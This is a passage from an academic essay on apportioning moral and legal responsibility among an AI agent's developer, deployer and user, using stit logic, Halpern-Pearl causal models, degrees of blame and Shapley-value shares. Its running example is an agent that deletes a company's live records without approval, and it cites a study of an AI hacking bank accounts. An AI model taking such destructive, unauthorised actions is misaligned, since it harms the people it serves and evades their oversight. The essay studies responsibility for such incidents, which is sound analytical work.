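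The main rival to higher-order responsibility is group responsibility, under which the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome is jointly responsible. Here that would be the deployer and the user, if we do not count the agent. Jiang and Naumov object that this spreads responsibility over the group and lets its members blame each other. Shi and Naumov mention doubts about treating people as one subject when they share no goal and may never have communicated. But higher-order responsibility does not always pick out one party either. In Beach's case, the board could also have avoided the gap by recommending clemency, so both the board and the legislature would have been responsible for it.

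Shi and Naumov also consider a party's responsibility for another party's being responsible. They think this could help when the direct actor is a child or a machine, because it directs attention to the guardian or the designer. It doesn't work well in the running case. On the chooser reading, the agent is responsible for the loss, but no human could have guaranteed that it would not be, so no human is responsible for the agent's responsibility. The idea also gives an odd result in the clemency case. If the governor refuses to release Beach, the board is responsible for the governor's responsibility even though it recommended his release, because it could have refused first.

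Higher-order responsibility also depends on what the parties know. Shi and Naumov describe two players who each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. If the coins match, neither player knew how to prevent the match. Neither knew how to prevent the responsibility gap either, because it occurs exactly when the coins match. The same is true at every higher order.

The same thing can happen in the running case. If the user cannot tell whether the approval step is on, then by the knowledge condition no human is responsible for any loss. To avoid this gap, the deployer would have to guarantee that no loss occurs, which it cannot do without a careful user. The deployer is therefore no longer responsible for the gap, so it can escape higher-order responsibility by hiding the setting from its users, which makes the system worse.

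### Checking large systems

The running case is small enough to check for gaps by hand. For larger systems, the difficulty depends on how the system is described. Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, shows that if the whole tree of possible choices is written out, a computer can find who is responsible in time proportional to the size of the tree. But forty yes-or-no choices in a row produce a tree with about a trillion outcomes, and a company that runs dozens of AI agents with separate permissions could easily have more than forty choices.

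A rule such as L = A and (not P or not U) is much shorter than its tree, and Jiang and Naumov study systems described by such rules, in which each party acts once in a fixed order. Complexity theorists classify questions about them by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is":

| Question | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system free of gaps? | For every bad outcome, is there a party with an option that would have led to a good one for every later choice by the others? | Π₃-complete |
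| Is it free of diffusion? | For every bad outcome, and for every two options with which two parties might have tried to prevent it, is there a way for at least one of them to fail? | Π₂-complete |
| Is it free of both? | Does every bad outcome have exactly one responsible party? | Π₂-complete |

"Complete" means that the question is at least as hard as every other question in its class. Every known method for answering such questions takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of choices. Higher-order responsibility is even harder to determine. Whether somebody is always responsible at order *d* or lower is a Π₂ₔ₊₁-complete question, so each further order adds two alternations.

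The last row of the table shows that checking for both gaps and diffusion is, surprisingly, easier than checking for gaps alone, because systems free of both have a very simple structure. Once one party can guarantee a good outcome, its choice must settle the outcome regardless of what anyone does later. Otherwise some later party could also have prevented the harm, and there would be diffusion. This is a severe restriction for AI deployments. When approvals are on, a user who reads the prompts can guarantee that the records survive, but an agent that can choose to stop by itself could also save them. A second line of defence of this kind always produces diffusion if the second party can bear responsibility.

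These are worst-case results, and real permission systems may have enough structure to be easy to check. Investigating one incident is also easier than certifying a whole system, because the parties' actual choices are known and the first "for every" is no longer needed. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on trying arrangements until one passes. That seems right for large systems, where a designer would do better to build in a veto at a known point than to search for gaps afterwards.

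### Which options count?

The President could have refused to authorise the launch, and the dean could have decided the question personally. Naumov and Tao include these options, which makes the President responsible for every launch and the dean responsible for everything the committee decides. Similarly, a deployer could choose not to deploy the agent. If the model includes this option, the deployer could have guaranteed that the agent deleted nothing, so the deployer is responsible for every loss the agent causes and the structural gap disappears.

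Some people would welcome this result because it agrees with Porter's principle about the humans who decide to delegate. But the verdict no longer distinguishes a deployer that switched off approvals from one that switched them on and happened to get a careless user. It also extends to the developer, who could have declined to release the model, and to the user, who could have cleared out the old files by hand. If every such refusal counts as an option, nearly everyone in the chain is responsible for nearly every outcome.

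We could count only the options that a party could reasonably be expected to take. A hospital could not reasonably be expected to give up a useful system if patients would die without it, whereas switching on an approval step is usually a small burden. This restriction gives better answers, but judging what was reasonable means judging what the party ought to have done, and the definition was supposed to depend only on what the parties were able to do.

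In one of Jiang and Naumov's own examples, who is responsible also depends on which options the model includes. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind ran into him and broke his neck. In their model, the lorry driver can either brake or continue, but the lorry is too heavy for braking to prevent the collision. The uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so he alone is responsible. If the model also let the lorry driver keep a greater distance, the driver would be responsible too, and most people would say the driver was the one at fault.

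Adding options can excuse parties as well as implicate them. Suppose the model allows the user to delete the live records by hand after the agent has finished. The agent could then no longer guarantee that the records survive by holding back, and the developer could no longer guarantee it by including the safety training. Nobody would be counterfactually responsible for the actual loss, not even the agent that caused it, although the user never thought of deleting anything by hand. Frankfurt's objection applies here too, with the user in the role of Black.

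The modeller therefore has much influence over the verdict, and after an accident each party has a reason to propose a list of options on which somebody else held the veto. A company can reduce this problem by settling the list in advance. Its contracts could state, for example, that the deployer decides whether an agent needs approval to delete data and that the user decides on each deletion. An investigator would then not have to ask whether the deployer should have stayed out of the AI business, but would still have to judge whether the list was fair.

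## Causal models and degrees of responsibility

A party is counterfactually responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Courts and computer scientists usually ask only whether the outcome would still have happened if the party had chosen differently and the others had behaved as they actually did. Structural causal models make this question precise, and the answer can come in degrees.

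### Equations and interventions

In a structural causal model, every variable that depends on others has an equation, such as L = A and (not P or not U) in the running case. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, because the right-hand side determines the left but not the other way round. If somebody restores the records by hand, L becomes 0 but A remains 1, since restoring the records doesn't undo the attempt to delete them. Whatever led the deployer to leave approvals off is a background factor in the model, and background factors cannot count as causes.

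An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened with approvals on, we set P to 1 and recalculate. The user still approves everything, so the company still loses the records.

A choice is a but-for cause of an outcome if changing that choice alone would have avoided the outcome. The agent's attempt is a but-for cause of the loss, and so is the developer's omission if the agent is a mechanism. The deployer's and the user's choices both fail the test, each only because the other party was careless. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match in it. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so the but-for test implies that neither caused the fire.

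The test also fails when one potential cause takes effect before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so her throw is not a but-for cause, even though it broke the bottle.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The remedy of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl is to apply the but-for test in slightly altered circumstances. In the 2005 version of their definition, a choice caused an outcome if it meets four conditions:

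1. The choice and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a setting of some of the other variables, under which a different choice would have avoided the outcome.
3. Under that contingency, the actual choice still leads to the outcome. It also does so if only part of the contingency holds, and if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
4. The cause includes nothing superfluous, such as the arsonist's sneezing as he dropped the match.

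For the deployer, the contingency is a careful user (U = 1). In that case, switching approvals on would have saved the records, and leaving approvals off would still have lost the records, so the deployer's choice was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the user under the contingency that approvals are on.

The third condition excludes Billy. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on him. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays intact even if he throws and Suzy doesn't. This reasoning works only if the model has a variable for whose rock hits. Halpern compares that variable to evidence in court about which side a bullet entered from. If two sub-agents both send a delete command, an investigator likewise needs to know which command removed the records.

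In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) simplifies the second condition by allowing other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values, which makes the third condition unnecessary. The deployer's choice is no longer a cause by itself, because the user actually was careless, but the deployer's and the user's choices together are a cause, and each is part of it. But-for causes are causes under every version of the definition. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

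In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) connect this definition with strategies. They prove that if a group's choices caused an outcome, the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that the others act as the causal model prescribes. In their example, a car approaches an obstacle while its driver is distracted, and a driving assistant brakes. The driver would not have braked, so the assistant's braking is a but-for cause of the car avoiding a collision. But the assistant could not have guaranteed a collision, since the driver might have looked up and braked. The assistant therefore caused the safe outcome but was not counterfactually responsible for it.

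### The NESS test and its repair

Under the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The test requires no imagined contingency. The deployer's omission and the user's carelessness both pass it.

The difficulty is deciding which conditions are sufficient for an outcome. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replies that Pamela must also be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that adding this condition doesn't make the original set any less sufficient, and that one could go on adding conditions, for example that nobody gave her an antidote.

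In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) argues that structural equations supply the definition of sufficiency that Wright needs. Facts are sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation produces it whatever values the other variables take, and causes further back must connect to the outcome through a chain of such links. Claire's poison then does not count as a cause, because the chain breaks where the poison would have taken effect.

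Even so, the repaired test gives some absurd results. Suppose the first of two assassins could fire a fatal shot that would make the victim collapse and so escape the second assassin's bullet. The first holds his fire, and the second kills the victim. The test counts holding fire as a cause of the death, because a chain runs from the first assassin's not shooting, through the victim's remaining upright, to the death. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition, that the alternative choice would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or part of it. Shooting would have done so, since it would also have killed the victim, so holding fire was not a cause.

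Beckers also gives a counterexample to Halpern's 2015 definition of causation in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, and it translates easily to a chain of AI agents. Someone gives sub-agent B access to the live records, and B leaves them alone. Sub-agent C, which runs only if B does nothing, then deletes them using its own access. If B had instead tried to delete the records without having access, the attempt would have failed and C would not have run, so the records would have survived. The 2015 definition therefore counts giving B access as part of a cause of the deletion. This is surely wrong, since nobody used that access. Beckers's own definition avoids this result.

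### How close was each party to being decisive?

Each of these definitions says only whether something was a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close it came to being decisive. If k is the smallest number of other variables that we must change before the outcome depends on a party's choice, the party's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

A party that did not cause the outcome has degree of responsibility 0. In an election that a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

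In the running case, the agent has degree 1, because the loss depends on its attempt without any change to the other variables. If the agent is a mechanism, the developer has degree 1 for the same reason. The deployer and the user each have degree 1/2, because the loss depends on each one's choice only after one change: making the user careful for the deployer, and switching on approvals for the user.

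| Model of the AI agent | Party | Saw to the loss (stit) | Counterfactually responsible | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Developer | No | Yes | 1 |
| Mechanism | Deployer | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| Mechanism | User | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| Chooser that acts last | Agent | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Chooser that acts last | Deployer | No | No | 1/2 |
| Chooser that acts last | User | No | No | 1/2 |

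If the agent is modelled as a chooser, only the agent is responsible under both older theories. The causal theory gives the deployer and the user a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in either model, and would do the same if the agent were a loaded die. This is because it takes the agent's attempt as a fact, whether or not the agent might have held back. The causal theory therefore has a considerable advantage over stit, since a company cannot lower its degree of responsibility by describing its software as an agent that makes choices.

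The table omits the developer of an agent whose behaviour is partly random. Halpern prefers equations without probabilities and puts chance into the background. We can suppose that background conditions settle, for each task, whether the agent would attempt the deletion with the training and whether it would without. If training never provokes an attempt that the untrained agent would not have made, it would have stopped a given attempt with probability

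1 − q₁/q₀

The developer's degree of responsibility is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. If training cuts the rate of attempts from one in ten to one in a billion, omitting it was almost certainly a but-for cause of the loss. This developer had no responsibility under the counterfactual definition.

The degrees here add up to 2, so they are not shares of the loss. Dividing the loss requires a different rule. A party's degree also falls as more of its colleagues neglect their jobs. Suppose that preventing a deletion takes four safeguards working together, each the job of a different party, and all four are missing. Each party has degree 1/4. If three had done their jobs, the fourth would have had degree 1 for the same omission. The measure is better suited to finding single points of failure, a use that Chockler and Halpern recommend, than to assessing fault.

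Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions alternatives, such as using 1/2ᵏ or giving some variables more weight than others. He cites evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the formula, but that people also consider how many different changes would make an act decisive.

Counting changes doesn't fully capture people's causal judgements. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports experiments about an AI that hacks bank accounts to make money. When the user had specified only the goal, participants rated the AI's causal role at 79.5 out of 100 and the user's at 50.9. When the user had also specified the hacking, the AI's rating fell to 62.2 and the user's rose to 82. Yet in that version participants thought the losses would have been about equally likely without the AI as without the user. They seem to have considered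 who decided on the hacking as well as whose contribution was necessary.

### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

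Suppose the deployer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the agent will attempt a bad deletion and, independently, a 0.5 chance that the user reads prompts. If there is no attempt, the records survive and the deployer's degree of responsibility is 0. If there is an attempt, the degree is 1 with a careful user and 1/2 with a careless one. The deployer's degree of blame for leaving approvals off is therefore

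0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15

Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the company actually lost the records.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the party's act directly with the alternatives. An act's blameworthiness relative to an alternative is the increase in the probability of the bad outcome, multiplied by a discount for the alternative's extra cost:

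(N − extra cost) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the cost reduces blame. The party's overall blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any alternative. The discount for cost explains why we don't blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

The deployer puts the probability of a loss at 0.2 with approvals off and 0.1 with approvals on, because the user reads prompts half the time. If approvals have an extra cost of 2 and N is 10, the discount factor is 0.8. Multiplying this by the 0.1 difference in probability gives the deployer a blameworthiness of 0.08.

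They define intention separately. Roughly, a party intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. He would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, so he did not intend her death. This definition separates aims from side effects, which Ramírez Abarca's logic does badly. An agent that ran the deletion to free up space, and would have run it even if the live records had been safe, did not intend to lose them.

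### When each expects the other to fail

Now suppose the deployer is certain that the user never reads prompts, while the user is certain that approvals are off. Neither expects to make any difference, so both have zero blameworthiness on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with overfishing. If every fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish, each may be only slightly blameworthy, and their individual figures may total far less than 1. They find this "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest also assessing the fishermen as a group. The deployer and the user together would then have a blameworthiness of 0.2, ignoring cost, but this leaves the problem of how to apportion it between them.

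Beckers wants a definition that holds the individuals responsible. He returns to the assassins, but now both shoot, the first one's bullet kills the victim, and each was certain that the other would shoot. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's standard neither is responsible, because neither raised the probability of death. Beckers considers this unacceptable. On his definition, a party is responsible for an outcome if its act caused the outcome and it believed one of two things about some alternative:

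- The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
- The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but made the party less likely to be its cause.

The first assassin meets the second condition because he would have avoided causing a death he thought was coming anyway by not shooting. If the two bullets had struck together, both assassins would be responsible. The deployer and the user who each expected the other to fail are also both responsible.

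The order of the two conditions matters. Beckers describes a man who believes a bomb has a 0.6 chance of exploding without his intervention, and who flips a switch that makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, flipping the switch lowers the chance that he causes the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. His action would be acceptable under a theory that required people only to avoid being causes.

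Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α is the weight given to causation itself. The table compares the three measures for a deployer who assigns a probability of 0.2 to a bad deletion attempt, ignoring the cost of approvals. Beckers's figures apply only if the loss occurs.

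| Deployer's probability that the user reads prompts | Chockler and Halpern's blame | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2α |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2α |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2α |

All three are lower when the deployer trusts the user less. This is reasonable if the deployer could only ask for approval, because asking a careless user achieves little. But a deployer who knows its users approve everything could also restrict the agent's access. If we add that option, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's figure returns to 0.2 before the discount for cost.

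### Applying the measures to decisions by people and AI

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, compute Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure using models that a program learns from data. They compare the results with human judgement on lung cancer staging, teamwork and trolley problems. If nobody supplies values for the outcomes, the program infers them by assuming that people tend to choose what is better, so it may learn to treat a common bad habit as acceptable.

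Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt the measure to systems in which an AI decides when it is confident and otherwise asks a human. They first ask how much more often such a system errs than humans working alone, with a discount for the effort it saves. They then sort individual errors by whether a human working alone would have made the same one:

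- **Avoidable errors**, which the human would not have made, are the responsibility of the AI and of whoever designed the rule for when it asks.
- **Inevitable errors**, which the human would have made too, are the human's responsibility if the AI asked. Otherwise they too are the responsibility of the AI and the rule's designer.

In their first case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. Agreement with the original grades was 0.478, where 1 is perfect, and they report a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This number is hard to interpret because their definition uses the difference between two probabilities of error, and a measure of agreement is not a probability.

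The second study used a set of 5,863 chest X-rays to test for pneumonia. A weak neural network served as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. The F1 score, which combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of pneumonia cases found, fell from 0.896 for the "doctor" alone to 0.831 for the combined system. There were 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The AI had asked for help with only two of the inevitable errors, so the scheme holds the human responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. Because the doctor was also a neural network, the study shows how the scheme assigns responsibility but provides no evidence about real doctors.

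In the 83 inevitable errors on which the AI did not ask, as in the running case, the AI was wrong and asking would not have helped. Qi and colleagues accept this, and rely instead on a standard that an AI should always consider asking. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the failure to ask a degree of responsibility of 1/2 without such a standard. However, it gives the same degree to the doctor's poor judgement, although nobody consulted the doctor. It seems wrong to hold people partly responsible for a mistake that they would have made if asked. The same doubt applies to the user in the running case, who never saw a prompt.

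Qi and colleagues also assign responsibility to the AI itself. In a causal model, humans don't bear more responsibility if the AI cannot bear any, because the deployer's degree of responsibility is 1/2 whether or not the agent's degree of 1 is assigned to anyone. People may allocate responsibility differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) investigates this by comparing how mock jurors allocate fault before and after the AI is removed as an option.

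### Who chooses the variables, and what is normal?

In one of Wright's examples, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first could only discharge 15 units or nothing, the second did not cause the injury under Halpern and Pearl's definition. If the first could also have discharged 4 units, the second was a cause, because 4 plus 13 is enough and 4 alone is not. Halpern replies that the variable's range of values should match the options the defendant really had, so a plant with only an on-off switch should get two values.

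That reply doesn't settle how finely to divide one party's conduct. Suppose we represent the deployer's omission by two variables, one for installing an approval step and one for applying it to deletions, and both are needed. The user's choice then becomes decisive only after two changes, so the user's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although only the description has changed. Giving each party a single variable for everything it chose avoids this, but then a deployer that neglected ten precautions counts the same as one that neglected only one.

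A deeper problem is that equations do not contain enough information to identify causes. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim would have died only with poison and no antidote, just as the forest would have survived only with no lightning and no match. The equations have the same form, yet the lightning helped to cause the fire and the antidote did not save anyone. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that a theory of causation must also represent what is normal. In a later version, developed with Hitchcock, the altered circumstances used to test for a cause must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

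This refinement can change who counts as a cause in the running case. To show that the deployer or the user caused the loss, we have to consider a situation in which approvals are switched on and the user reads them. If "normal" means what people usually do, and most users approve everything, this situation may be less normal than the actual one. Neither human would then be a cause, and carelessness would be excused because it is common. If "normal" means what people ought to do, both remain causes, each with degree of responsibility 1/2.

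Halpern acknowledges that a modeller can remove almost any cause by choosing what to rank as normal. He replies that the law supplies standards, such as regulations, contracts and the conduct of a reasonable person. For example, if a seat belt meets the legal standard but breaks in an extreme crash, we blame the circumstances instead of the belt. This is a good answer for deployments with clear rules, but it makes causation depend on what the parties ought to have done.

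He also defends the dependence on models in general. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, most people may focus on the drinking, a road engineer on the sharp curve and a politician on the legal drinking age. Each of them can learn something from their own model. He thinks it is better to argue openly about which model fits than about the word "cause". That is persuasive when the aim is to prevent further accidents, but less so when the aim is to decide who is responsible for one that has happened, because each party then has as much reason to favour a convenient model as a convenient list of options.

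### Ignorance that is itself a fault

Because the degree of blame depends on an agent's beliefs, an ignorant agent can receive less blame than an informed one. Suppose the developer's documentation warns about deletions. A deployer that never opened it, and so assigned probability 0 to a bad attempt, has a degree of blame of 0, while a deployer that read the warning and estimated the probability at 0.2 has a degree of 0.15.

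Chockler and Halpern reply that one may use the beliefs the party should have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing its danger to patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed, but a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known and checked. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point about a drunk driver who was confident of driving safely. For the deployer, we would replace 0 with the probability that a reader of the documentation would have assigned.

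Judging the deployer by what everybody knows after the accident would be too harsh. It would then be certain that the agent attempted the deletion and the user was careless, so the deployer's degree of blame would equal its degree of responsibility, 1/2, even if no amount of care could have revealed the danger beforehand.

We can assess the deployer's earlier decision not to read the documentation by its actual beliefs at that time, provided it suspected that the documentation contained something important. If the thought never occurred to it, its degree of blame for not reading is also 0, and we again need to say what it should have believed.

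## Dividing responsibility into shares

Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1. In the running case, the parties' degrees of responsibility for the loss add up to 2. Suppose two nurses each promise to give a patient some medicine and neither does. Either nurse alone could have prevented the harm, and one nurse's carelessness does not make the other less at fault.

Shares of financial compensation, however, must add up to the whole. If the lost records were worth $600,000, the customers should get $600,000 in total, not twice that. Developers who train several AI agents as a team have a similar need. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing a team's score among its agents so that each can learn from its own part.

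### The Shapley value

The usual way to divide a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It requires a number v(J) for every group J of parties, such as the harm that the group's choices guaranteed. Now imagine that the parties join one at a time. A party's marginal contribution is the amount by which v rises when it joins, and its share is the average of this over all possible orders. With n parties, the share of party i is

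Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

where the sum covers every group J that does not include i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of J come before i. These orders are only a device for averaging and have nothing to do with who acted first.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and additivity. Some of these properties suit responsibility better than others.

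Efficiency means that the shares add up to the value of the whole group. Applied to responsibility, this assumes that it can be divided into portions. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, mention the philosopher David Cooper's comparison of collective responsibility to a delicious stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so no ingredient supplies a definite fraction of it. The comparison is a good objection to treating shares as measurements of moral responsibility, but it has less force against a rule for dividing costs, because somebody has to bear every part of a cost.

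Symmetry means that two parties who make the same difference to every group get equal shares. The deployer and the user in the running case do, so they must get equal shares even if the deployer is a company with a security team and the user is a new employee who never saw a prompt. Symmetry is fair only if v already reflects what the parties knew and what precautions would have cost them.

A null player, one who makes no difference to any group, gets no share of responsibility. This rightly excludes the office cleaner, but it also excludes company B in the 80-kilogram version of the river example, the same odd result as under Sergot's definition.

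Additivity means that a party's share in two matters combined is the sum of its shares in each. This is reasonable for two separate bills, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that it is often unclear what adding two games together means, and cites game theorists who call the property "mathematically convenient". Friedenberg and Halpern instead require strong monotonicity, which says that if a party contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value combines this with efficiency and symmetry. Strong monotonicity is much easier to defend here than additivity because it connects a party's share to its contributions.

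### Dividing a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern extend Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness to groups, to cover cases like that of the deployer and the user who each expected the other to fail. They measure each group's blameworthiness by how much its members could have reduced the probability of the harm by coordinating, discounted for the cost of coordinating. They then use the Shapley value to divide the full group's blameworthiness among its members. Without the discount, the deployer and the user each have a blameworthiness of 0 alone and 0.2 together, so each gets a share of 0.1.

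The shares also reflect who could have organised the others. Suppose the deployer alone could have switched on approvals and trained its users to read them, but the cost of doing so halves its blameworthiness to 0.1. Suppose also that acting together would have cost nothing. The deployer's share is then 0.15, the average of 0.1 and 0.2, and the user's is 0.05.

Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a seven-member committee that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members voted against it, although everybody thought it should pass. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that each member who joined in pressuring the others would raise those chances by five percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000 units. The group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If the cost had been only 500, the group's figure would be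 the same but hers would rise to 0.120. With the cost at 2,000, if she had thought pressure less effective, the group's figure would fall to 0.317 and hers would rise slightly, to 0.079, because more would have depended on her own vote. Even a member who voted yes has a blameworthiness of 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others.

### Two cars on an icy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility according to what the parties did rather than what they believed. For a group J, v(J) is the probability of harm if its members act as they actually did and everyone else does whatever would best avoid the harm. Without chance, v(J) is 1 if the group's choices guaranteed the harm and 0 if they did not, so the rule starts from the same test as stit.

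In one example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in the snow. The first has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance. They crash if neither stops, and in this case neither brakes.

| Vehicles held to not braking | Lowest possible probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

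Each vehicle joins first in one order and second in the other, so the shares are:

- **First vehicle:** ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- **Second vehicle:** ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Together they bear 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The other 0.12 is assigned to neither, because the risk would have been 0.12 even if both had braked.

The first vehicle gets a larger share because braking would probably have stopped it. If the second vehicle had perfect brakes and still did not use them, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.6 and the first vehicle's would fall to 0.4. This makes sense as a judgement of the decision not to brake. But a manufacturer could reduce its share by fitting worse brakes, unless the model includes the choice of brakes.

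In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) identify a related problem with the Shapley value, which can raise a party's blame when that party improves its behaviour and nobody else changes theirs. Suppose the agent is certain to attempt the deletion, and the deployer can install either an approval step or a filter that stops one bad deletion in ten, but not both. The user approves everything. With the approval step, the records are certain to be lost, and Mu and Najib's rule gives the deployer 0.05 and the user 0.95. If the deployer replaces the step with the filter, the probability of a loss falls to 0.9, but the deployer's share rises to 0.45. A deployer that wanted to minimise its share would therefore keep the approval step even if it knew the step was useless. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a different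 rule that avoids this problem but leaves some of the blame unassigned.

### The running case in six orders

Suppose the agent in the running case is a chooser. The developer's training affects only the odds of the agent's choice, and the rule treats that choice as the agent's own, so the developer is a null player. That leaves three parties, who can join in six orders. In each order, one party completes a group that guarantees the loss.

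| Order of joining | Group that guarantees the loss | Party that completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, deployer, user | Agent and deployer | Deployer |
| Agent, user, deployer | Agent and user | User |
| Deployer, agent, user | Deployer and agent | Agent |
| Deployer, user, agent | All three | Agent |
| User, agent, deployer | User and agent | Agent |
| User, deployer, agent | All three | Agent |

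The agent completes the group in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The deployer and the user get 1/6 each.

A Shapley division can instead be based on which groups could have prevented the loss, given what everyone else actually did. This gives the same shares as the division based on guarantees, even though stit and the but-for test give different answers about who is responsible for the loss. Reading the first row backwards shows why. The user alone could not have saved the records, because approvals were off, but the user and the deployer together could have, so the deployer is again decisive. The same happens in every order.

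The shares depend on how we describe the outcome. If we describe it as "a loss with approvals off", which is also accurate, the user makes no difference to whether it occurs, and the agent and the deployer get 1/2 each. A user who can get the others to accept this description can therefore reduce their own share to zero and triple the deployer's.

This example also contradicts one of Mu and Najib's results. They argue that if two avoidable outcomes cannot both occur, a party's share for "one or the other" is the sum of its shares for each. A loss with approvals off and a loss with approvals on are two such outcomes. The second did not happen, so nobody has a share in it. The sums are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but the actual shares for "a loss" are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The example does not affect their proofs of efficiency, symmetry and the null player property.

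### Who takes the agent's share?

If the agent cannot bear responsibility, no one is responsible for two thirds of the loss. The deployer and the user would each pay $100,000 of the $600,000, and the customers would lose the other $400,000. There are several ways to reassign the agent's share.

We could treat the agent as a mechanism. The developer's omission then takes the place of the agent's attempt in all six orders, and the developer gets the 2/3. We could instead treat the attempt as a fixed fact. Either human's carelessness is then enough to guarantee the loss, so whichever joins first completes the group, and each gets 1/2. For the same conduct, the deployer owes $100,000 under the first approach and $300,000 under the second.

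Treating the agent as a loaded die gives results in between. Let e = 1 − q₁/q₀ be the probability that safety training would have stopped a given attempt. Mu and Najib's rule then divides q₀, the probability of a loss, giving the developer a fraction 2e/3 of it and the deployer and the user 1/2 − e/3 each.

| Treatment of the agent | Agent | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
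| Mechanism | – | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Attempt taken as fixed | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loaded die, training halves attempts | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

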